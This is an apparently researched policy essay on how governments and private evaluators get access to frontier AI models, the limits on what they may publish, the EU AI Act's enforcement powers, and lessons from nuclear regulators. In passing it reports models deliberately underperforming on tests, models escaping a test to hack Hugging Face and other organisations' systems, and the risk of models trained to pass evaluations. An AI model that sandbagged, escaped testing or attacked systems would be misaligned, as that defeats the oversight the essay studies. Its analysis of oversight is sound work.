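According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), private testers first sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then gives them access, by default to a version of the model that it plans to release. If a test requires more, OpenAI may provide a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. It has also let some testers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning written out before an answer, because this can reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. Testers may also receive some of OpenAI's own results, and where necessary OpenAI agrees not to store what they type.

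Developers frequently give government testers at CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where staff can use questions they could never send to a company's ordinary servers.

Testers who receive a model early have more time to find faults, but the company may change the model before releasing it. OpenAI has tried to deal with this by giving outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final candidates for release, according to its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. In the same response, OpenAI listed the American and British institutes among the outside bodies it had worked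 with.

The developer largely controls how much time testers have. In AISI's first year, its quickest round of tests took one to two weeks, so a company that hands over a model ten days before launch leaves little or no time for expert red teaming. Testing tied to a launch can also miss models that a company uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models whether or not they planned to release them.

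The developer normally sees the results first. In the United States, staff from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce.

A developer that declines to take part faces no automatic consequence. The review body can test the model as an ordinary customer after its release, and it can complain to ministers or the press. Officials might also retaliate using another law, but cooperating does not rule that out. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable before the Commerce Department used export controls against it in June 2026.

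### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute formed partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, records what each side intends to do and is usually not legally binding.

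The new versions of the agreements reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST. An administration can therefore change what its testers look for by renegotiating, without a vote in Congress, though each company has to agree.

NIST named no agreement with Meta, so Tom's Hardware overstated the coverage when it concluded that every major American frontier laboratory was now taking part in testing before release.

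The companies may have had motives besides public spirit. Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering government clearance for new models. The three agreements must have taken longer than a day to negotiate, but a company that expects compulsory rules has good reason to join a scheme it can leave.

The public knows which five companies signed and that the agreements broadly cover tests before and after release, joint research and classified work. NIST did not specify in its announcement how much notice a company must give, how long testers keep their access, or whether a company can withdraw during a test. It also did not say whether a company can object to CAISI publishing a result, which is the most important term for independence. The Commerce Department removed its web page about the three new agreements later that month.

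NIST said that by 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that companies give CAISI access to their models, but the total is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the models or say what counts as one evaluation. A hacking test and a biology test of the same model might count as one evaluation or two. The total also seems to include tests done after release. However evaluations are counted, CAISI had published only a small fraction of this work, and its reports on Chinese models mostly didn't depend on these agreements.

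### Britain and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

AISI's access depends partly on companies' public promises. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers committed to assessing the risks of their frontier models. They agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", by independent testers, their home governments or other bodies those governments chose.

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model. The release did not include a model card, the document in which Google usually reports on safety testing. Fortune (2025) pointed out on 9 April that the card was still missing, although Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for major new models. Google published a card later.

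That August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The signatories complained that Google had published its safety information late and had mentioned outside testers without naming them or confirming that AISI was among them. They asked Google for a definite timetable for publishing future safety reports. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned in TIME that if companies like Google treated such promises as optional, it could lead to a dangerous race to release powerful models without proper safeguards.

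A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied to TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said the company's models underwent rigorous checks by AISI and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

TIME confirmed that Google had not given AISI the model before releasing it, so any testing by AISI must have happened afterwards. Google's statement that AISI had tested the model could still be true, but Google did not say when the testing took place, which was the point in dispute.

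Google's reading of its promise was also defensible. "As appropriate" leaves the company a lot of discretion, and Britain's is not obviously the home government of an American company, even though DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because testing after release can still lead to repairs but comes too late to keep the model from people who want to misuse it.

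The way the facts came out is also a bad sign for AISI's independence. The public learned from a magazine, five months after the release, that AISI had no early access. AISI presumably knew when it had received the model. It may have kept quiet because of a confidentiality agreement, because it wanted early access to the next Gemini, or because it did not see commenting on companies' promises as its job. There is no public evidence of which it was. If AISI had been required to publish the date it received each model, the public would have known in March, without AISI revealing any secrets.

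On 13 October 2026, a Commons committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on subjects including how they work with AISI, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI appeared at the same session, five weeks after the committee's chair complained about how hard it was to arrange a meeting.

### What private evaluators can publish

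In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

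Several of these evaluators have published their terms, including METR in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older terms between METR and Anthropic.

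| Agreement | What the company can keep out of print | What the evaluator can disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private testers at OpenAI, from contract excerpts of November 2025 (OpenAI) | Everything, because OpenAI must approve publication in writing | The contract treats its own terms as confidential |
| METR at Anthropic, older terms (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Everything, because Anthropic could veto the review | METR reported that Anthropic had a veto and did not use it |
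| METR at Anthropic, newer terms (METR) | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic cut anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months (Apollo Research) | Confidential information, and most of what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it | How cuts and refusals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks (Transluce) | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

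The French technology site Clubic presented the absence of a veto as the main news about METR's placement at Anthropic (Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The change is an improvement, but under the new terms Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the old terms, Anthropic could have blocked METR's review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, none of which altered its conclusions.

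The earlier review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The later assessment had more redactions because it drew on a large amount of other confidential material, not because Anthropic had become more secretive. Evaluators with deeper access usually have more to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of independence.

Anthropic's reason for the cuts was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published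 that disagreement while its staff still depended on Anthropic for access.

Readers have to trust METR on much of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such trust is a weak basis for safety standards because scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR's own account supports this argument, since METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted that evidence differently, but they will not be able to see it.

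OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the programme fell short of Altman's pledge but was welcome because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

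One of Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, is worth copying. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has a different safeguard. Its unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see anything withheld from the public.

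OpenAI can also ask for time to fix problems before publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include such a period, and the November protocols also provide for such periods. A delay is sensible when a report would show attackers how to exploit an unrepaired fault, but it needs a fixed end, or a company could use it as a veto.

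Neither the British nor the American government has announced terms that would let its testers disclose that a company had removed something. Some private evaluators have better protection on this point, at least on paper.

### Why a government might prefer to ask

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up and easy to change. Britain's AISI could start work without waiting for Parliament, whereas the European Commission got its power to demand access in August 2026, almost three years after Britain founded AISI. NIST drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, while a law that described the wrong kind of access could take years to amend.

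A company's employees may also speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine their employer. A company that receives a legal demand will probably have its lawyers answer, and they have good reason to supply only what the law requires. A tester learns more from an engineer who volunteers that a safeguard fails when users write in another language than from a list of documents.

Cooperation can also allow reviews that outsiders could not do alone. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Testing this required large-scale retraining, and few outside groups have enough computing power for that. OpenAI therefore ran the experiments itself and spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. It changed the procedure after hearing their advice and, although no law required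 it to, published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others.

Finally, an agreement can cover companies that a country's laws cannot easily reach. Britain could regulate models sold in Britain, but it would struggle to enforce a demand for an unreleased model on a server in California, and the company could respond by not selling the finished model in Britain. AISI has nevertheless tested unreleased American models. For a country of Britain's size, being useful to developers may get its testers access earlier than a legal threat would.

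### How goodwill could soften a finding

If AISI hopes to get access to a company's next model in three months, it has a reason to soften its report on the current one, even if nobody at the company asks it to. Suppose that it breaks a model's safeguards in an afternoon, two weeks before launch. It could truthfully report either that the safeguards failed within hours or that the tests "identified opportunities to strengthen" them.

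Ministers may also want to stay on good terms with the company. In February 2025 the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The government hoped to sign similar agreements with other leading AI companies. A unit other than AISI negotiated the Anthropic agreement, and there is no sign that the agreement affected any test, but it gives the government another reason to find a harsh finding about Anthropic awkward.

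A company can also weaken a finding without changing the text, by limiting what the testers can examine. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed their pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion about whether OpenAI's models might act against users. An inconclusive result is much easier for a company to accept than confirmation of a problem, and a hurried reader may think it means there is no problem.

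There is no documented case of AISI or CAISI softening a conclusion to keep its access. OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities, which is some evidence that it does not soften its conclusions. Neither company is known to have cut off AISI's access over these findings, although a report in September 2026 suggested that both might withhold future models from it.

That evidence is biased, because most published findings are ones that the developer could fix or was willing to print. Nobody outside knows how AISI would describe a serious fault that a company refused to fix before a launch. In the documented cases, such as those at Anthropic and OpenAI, depending on developers affected what evaluators could examine and what evidence they could show. Any effect on evaluators' conclusions would be much harder to detect, since a tester who softened their wording would have no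 reason to record it.

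## Compulsory powers to obtain information and test models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a frontier developer's documents, test its models, require changes and fine it for refusing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first three powers as a sequence designed to escalate. The United States has no equivalent law for frontier models, but in October 2026 its consumer protection agency used a general power to demand some of the same kinds of documents.

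### From a request to an order

The mildest power, in Article 91 of the AI Act, lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they are complying with the Act. It does not have to suspect a danger first. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

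Testing a model requires a stronger reason. Under Article 92, the AI Office must consult the board of member states before it evaluates a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can then do so only if documents from the developer don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

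The Act gives little detail about access beyond mentioning source code and APIs, which let one program send requests to another. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out what access covers. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are enough to run a copy of it. It can also demand access to the servers that host the model and to everything the developer's own employees can see.

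The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do. A developer that could read the testers' questions might work out which danger worried them and prepare its defence, or train the model to pass the tests.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It must consider whether the experts share owners, staff or money with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible protection against capture, but it could count against groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which know frontier models well because they have worked inside the companies.

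Article 93 covers what happens next. As set out in RGPD's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the Commission can ask a developer to do three things:

- Comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU.
- Reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
- Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk itself, Article 93 lets the Commission make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

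Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex. Under that regulation, authorities must give exact reasons for a decision, explain how to appeal, and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before they act. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. It can also see the documents those findings are based on, with other companies' secrets removed.

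### What a refusal costs

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a required measure, and refusing access to a model. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

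A small developer with an annual turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, or three-quarters of its turnover, because 3% of its turnover is only €600,000 and the higher limit applies. For a developer with a turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is 3%, which is €9 billion or about 11 days' turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The maximum is therefore much harsher for a small company, although the Commission has to keep the actual fine proportionate.

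The maximum fine for refusing a test is the same as for breaking a safety rule. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The Commission would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, which would be difficult without testing it.

If a developer misses its first deadline, the Commission can send a second request, and only then does the developer risk a fine for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

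The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step, even a new request for documents, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. This could help against political pressure, because commissioners who do not want to fine an American company during a trade dispute can postpone the case without losing the power to impose a fine later. They could also use the same rule to avoid acting on an awkward case.

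### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious reason to use these powers arose just before they took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July.

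The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that it had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how they stopped people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored the use of released models. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules.

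Virkkunen said that some developers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. This is an efficient use of a small staff, but a company on good terms with the Office may avoid a formal demand. The Office therefore has to make sure that it questions companies as thoroughly in informal talks as it does in formal requests.

In October the inquiry turned to the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc dates these requests to October, so they may have been a second round after the August requests.

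On 4 December Bloomberg reported, and Reuters relayed, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. People familiar with the matter said these could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December there was no sign that either investigation had opened.

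The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask more questions and test a model before it opens a formal investigation. Opening one would start the procedure that can end in a fine, and would commit the Commission to ending the case with a formal decision even if it found no grounds to fine anyone.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these incidents because both happened during tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this reading, a company could let an unreleased model do a lot of damage without breaking the part of the Act that the AI Office enforces, although it might break other laws, such as those on hacking.

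Bloomberg's sources disagreed, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The wording also leaves room for argument because it exempts models that are not yet on the market. A model already on sale in Europe would not become exempt again when its developer tested it again, so whether the exemption applies may depend on which models escaped.

The Commission could also rely on its own earlier guidance. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company whose staff use an unreleased model for everyday programming might therefore fall under this rule. A test in a sealed environment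 is harder to describe as putting a system into service.

For a model that nobody outside the company has used, the lawyers' reading fits the text of the law better, but the Commission's reading fits its purpose better, since an agent that attacks people's computers does the same harm whether or not it was on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can legally test a model only from about the point where pre-deployment evaluation ends. AISI and CAISI regularly see models before that point, though they have no legal right to test them.

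### The US Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the FTC was investigating the two companies. On 14 October, the FTC sent them civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. According to Axios, as summarised in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Those details came from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation.

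Regulators can use consumer law to obtain safety documents because companies make public claims about safety. If a developer told customers that its agents stayed within their instructions while its engineers were recording escapes, the claim could be deceptive, and the FTC would need the internal records to find out. The FTC does not need a legal definition of a frontier model to do this, and no research exemption like the one in the AI Act limits what it can ask about.

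But this is an indirect way to review a model. The FTC investigates whether a company misled or harmed its customers, and a developer could be honest about a very dangerous product. The reported demands covered documents, not access to the models. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, and the company can then argue that the demand is too broad.

The same source told Axios that the FTC would later send demands to third-party AI organisations and make senior AI executives testify. Bot Mutiny's summary does not name the organisations. If they include outside evaluators, the FTC could obtain evidence from them even if they had agreed with a developer not to publish it.

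The investigation also raises the question of political use, because the power to obtain any company's internal records would be a convenient way to punish one that had annoyed the president. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic for months, and the FTC's head also helps to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Even a lawful investigation that finds no wrongdoing can cost a company a great deal in legal fees and lost business.

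No public evidence shows that politics drove the FTC's investigation. The FTC sent demands to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and both companies had admitted to serious incidents that would interest a consumer agency under any president. A political motive is still hard to rule out, because the FTC could have sent the same 50 pages of questions for political reasons. Better evidence would come from comparing how the FTC treats companies with similar incidents but different relations with the White House. This comparison is more important because the president has power over American commissions.

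### Compulsion and voluntary access compared

Voluntary access usually comes earlier. Developers have given AISI and CAISI unreleased models, while the Commission's right to demand one before release is in doubt. But a reviewer that relies on voluntary access may have to wait. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, according to The Next Web. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* reported that OpenAI had offered its newest model, while several meetings with Anthropic had not produced a similar offer. Anthropic agreed less than two months before the Commission's powers took effect, but there is no public evidence of whether the approaching deadline was a reason.

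Compulsion can also be slow. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests documents, access or changes. The company can ask for more time or challenge a decision in the EU courts. A challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, but the company can ask the judges to suspend it. More than four months after the Commission gained its powers, it was still reading replies about incidents from July. When a fault needs fixing before a launch next month, being able to call a cooperative engineer is more useful than having the right to demand the model's weights.

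On paper, the Commission's employee-level access is much deeper than what OpenAI gave Apollo and Transluce, and developers must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. But in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the Commission had only requested information by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how well the deeper powers work. The Office is still seeking outside experts' advice on embedded evaluations of the most powerful models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. It would also need enough skilled staff to use employee-level access well, and somewhere secure to keep a copy of the model.

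The candour of voluntary and compelled answers is harder to compare. Engineers may be franker with a tester who cannot fine their employer, and the Act expressly allows lawyers to reply to the Commission for their clients. But a company that misleads the Commission, even through carelessness, risks a fine, while one that misleads a voluntary tester normally risks only its reputation. The October requests are slight evidence that compulsion produces more complete information, since the Office asked formally only after finding the voluntary documents insufficient. The replies are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they were any better.

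The Commission can use its powers on foreign companies because the AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, which gives the Commission a contact there. These powers are effective because most large developers want European customers. They are much weaker against a company that sells nothing in Europe or keeps its best model for its own staff. Voluntary agreements can cover both cases if the company is willing.

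A reviewer with legal powers can still begin by asking for voluntary cooperation, as the Commission did in the summer of 2026. Using requests backed by legal powers is probably better than using either alone, because a developer knows that the reviewer can compel it to cooperate. The Commission also has less reason than AISI or CAISI to fear losing access over a harsh report, at least once a model is on sale.

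### Why access does not protect the report

The AI Act's powers mainly concern obtaining evidence, which is separate from the right to publish a conclusion. Suppose the Office's testers get a model's weights and show that its safeguards against helping to make a virus fail within an hour. The developer could not lawfully have refused them access. But the implementing regulation does not require evaluation results to be published, and the testers' superiors in the Commission decide what happens to their report.

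The rules for outside experts have the same gap. The experts must be independent of developers and keep confidential any sensitive information they receive. The regulation gives the Commission three grounds for ending an expert's appointment: serious doubts about independence from developers, poor protection of secrets, and clear proof from a developer that the expert does not qualify. Reaching an unwelcome conclusion is not one of the grounds, which gives experts modest protection. But the Commission chooses the experts and can choose someone else next time.

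The Commission has more freedom to disclose evidence than a voluntary tester such as METR, which could not overrule Anthropic's cuts to its report. In formal proceedings a company can claim that a passage is a business secret, but the Commission can reject the claim or find an overriding interest in disclosure. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision that sets a release date at least a week after the decision.

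The Act therefore does more to stop a developer from weakening a finding than to stop the commissioners from doing so. The commissioners could accept a developer's binding promise to improve its safeguards and close the matter without saying how badly the old ones had failed, and the developer would have no reason to complain. It could not demand to see the file until the Commission issued preliminary findings against it, and even then it could not see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The Commission could keep a tester's blunt first draft among those documents and put a milder version in its decision.

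## Nuclear regulators as independent commissions

Nuclear power has the longest record of safety reviewers placed outside government departments. The United States made this change in 1974 and Japan in 2012, both after years in which the same part of government promoted and regulated reactors. In 2025 and 2026, the American commission lost much of the protection for its independence.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

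Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and the commission at first worked mainly on nuclear weapons and reactor development. In 1954 Congress allowed commercial nuclear power and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics thought the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant locations were too weak, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

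The Atomic Energy Commission first tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. In 1961 it put its regulators under their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different site. But the same commissioners still ran both functions, and in 1973 they asked Congress to separate the two by law. In the EU's AI Office, one director oversees both the testers and the units that promote AI, which is roughly the degree of separation the commission had in 1961.

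The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. According to AllGov, both supporters and critics of nuclear power favored the split. Supporters had good reason to, because a safety approval does little to reassure people who live next to a reactor if it comes from a body that also promotes reactors.

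### The American commission's protections

The U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers* section gives the NRC these protections:

- The president appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent. Each serves five years, and one term ends every summer.
- No more than three commissioners can belong to the same party.
- The president can remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".
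- Each commissioner has one vote and full access to the information the job requires. At least three must be present for a decision.
- Commissioners can't hold any other job.

Fixed terms and limits on dismissal work best together. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and “For Cause” Removal Provisions* concludes that the combination has given officeholders considerable independence from presidents.

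The nuclear industry pays for most of the NRC's work. Companies pay by the hour for reviews of their applications, and those with licences also pay annual fees. Congress still decides each year how much the NRC can spend.

The president's power over the chair was always a weak point in the design. The president chooses the chair and can demote the chair to ordinary commissioner at any time. The chair supervises the staff, distributes their work and controls spending, so a new president could change who ran the NRC from the first day in office without dismissing anyone.

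### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministry also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between jobs promoting it and jobs regulating it.

Japan had already joined the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. Article 8 requires each country to ensure "an effective separation" between its regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty sets no penalty for breaking this rule, and countries can disagree about what counts as "effective". In 2007 an IAEA review team judged that the Japanese regulator was effectively independent of the ministry's energy arm, but suggested making this clearer in law.

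In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed its own inquiry, which in July 2012 called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

The inquiry found that the regulators had been captured and called their independence "a mockery". The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its electricity. The safety agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but did not order it to act. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told the power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for its decision. The safety agency also failed to pass on precautions that the United States had adopted after the attacks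 of 11 September 2001. The inquiry thought these precautions might have prevented the accident.

Parliament had passed a law to replace the regulators about two weeks before the inquiry reported. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September with a chair and four other commissioners. The prime minister appoints them for five years with parliament's consent and can dismiss them only for reasons listed in the law. The authority is attached to the Ministry of the Environment, but the law requires its commissioners to exercise their powers independently. A "no-return rule" is meant to stop its staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power, because officials who expect to return have a reason to avoid displeasing them.

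The authority's record is good but not perfect. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first refusal under the rules adopted after Fukushima. But in 2022 its staff held undisclosed meetings with industry ministry officials about letting reactors run for more than 60 years. When the commissioners approved that change in February 2023, one of them, the geologist Akira Ishiwata, publicly voted against it because no new scientific finding supported it. If a single director had run the authority, the public might never have heard about the disagreement.

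### The 2025 orders and the dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), which covers independent agencies generally but exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. These agencies must send important draft rules to a White House office for review before publishing them. The White House budget office can, within the law, forbid them to spend money on particular activities, and their staff must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. For a body that tests AI models, the spending power would matter most, because the White House could leave its testers in their jobs but stop them from paying for one kind of test.

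Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that, in practice, the public sees a draft nuclear rule only after the NRC and the White House have agreed on it, and the president settles any disagreement. Outsiders therefore can't tell which changes came from the White House. A person familiar with the discussions told Camacho that the aim was "no daylight" between the NRC and the White House.

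Executive Order 14300 of 23 May, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), tells the NRC to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission alongside safety. The NRC must decide within 18 months whether to license a new reactor and within a year whether to let an old one keep running, and limits on the fees it can charge enforce both deadlines. The order also tells the NRC to cut staff, rewrite its regulations within 18 months and shrink its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum.

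The new mission partly reverses the 1974 split, although Congress had already moved in that direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Another part of the order goes further. If the Energy or Defense Department has tested a reactor design and shown that it works safely, the NRC must not revisit the risks that the department has already addressed. The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, can therefore settle some safety questions for the regulator.

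Three weeks later, on Friday 13 June, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair. The email to Hanson said only that his position was "terminated effective immediately", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", which is not one of the three reasons for removal in the statute. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that Hanson was the first commissioner fired by a president since the NRC opened in 1975.

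Some supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, warned that arbitrary dismissals created uncertainty that could delay new reactors. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had argued for lighter rules, resigned that summer, citing family reasons. Camacho's sources say she had been furious after a White House meeting at which a senior official made clear that the energy secretary was in charge of the NRC.

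### The NRC since the orders

In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh, a Republican, chair of the NRC. Nieh said in June that the NRC agreed with the administration about faster licensing but was not compromising on safety. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the NRC had already that year approved a fuel plant and given a construction permit to TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company.

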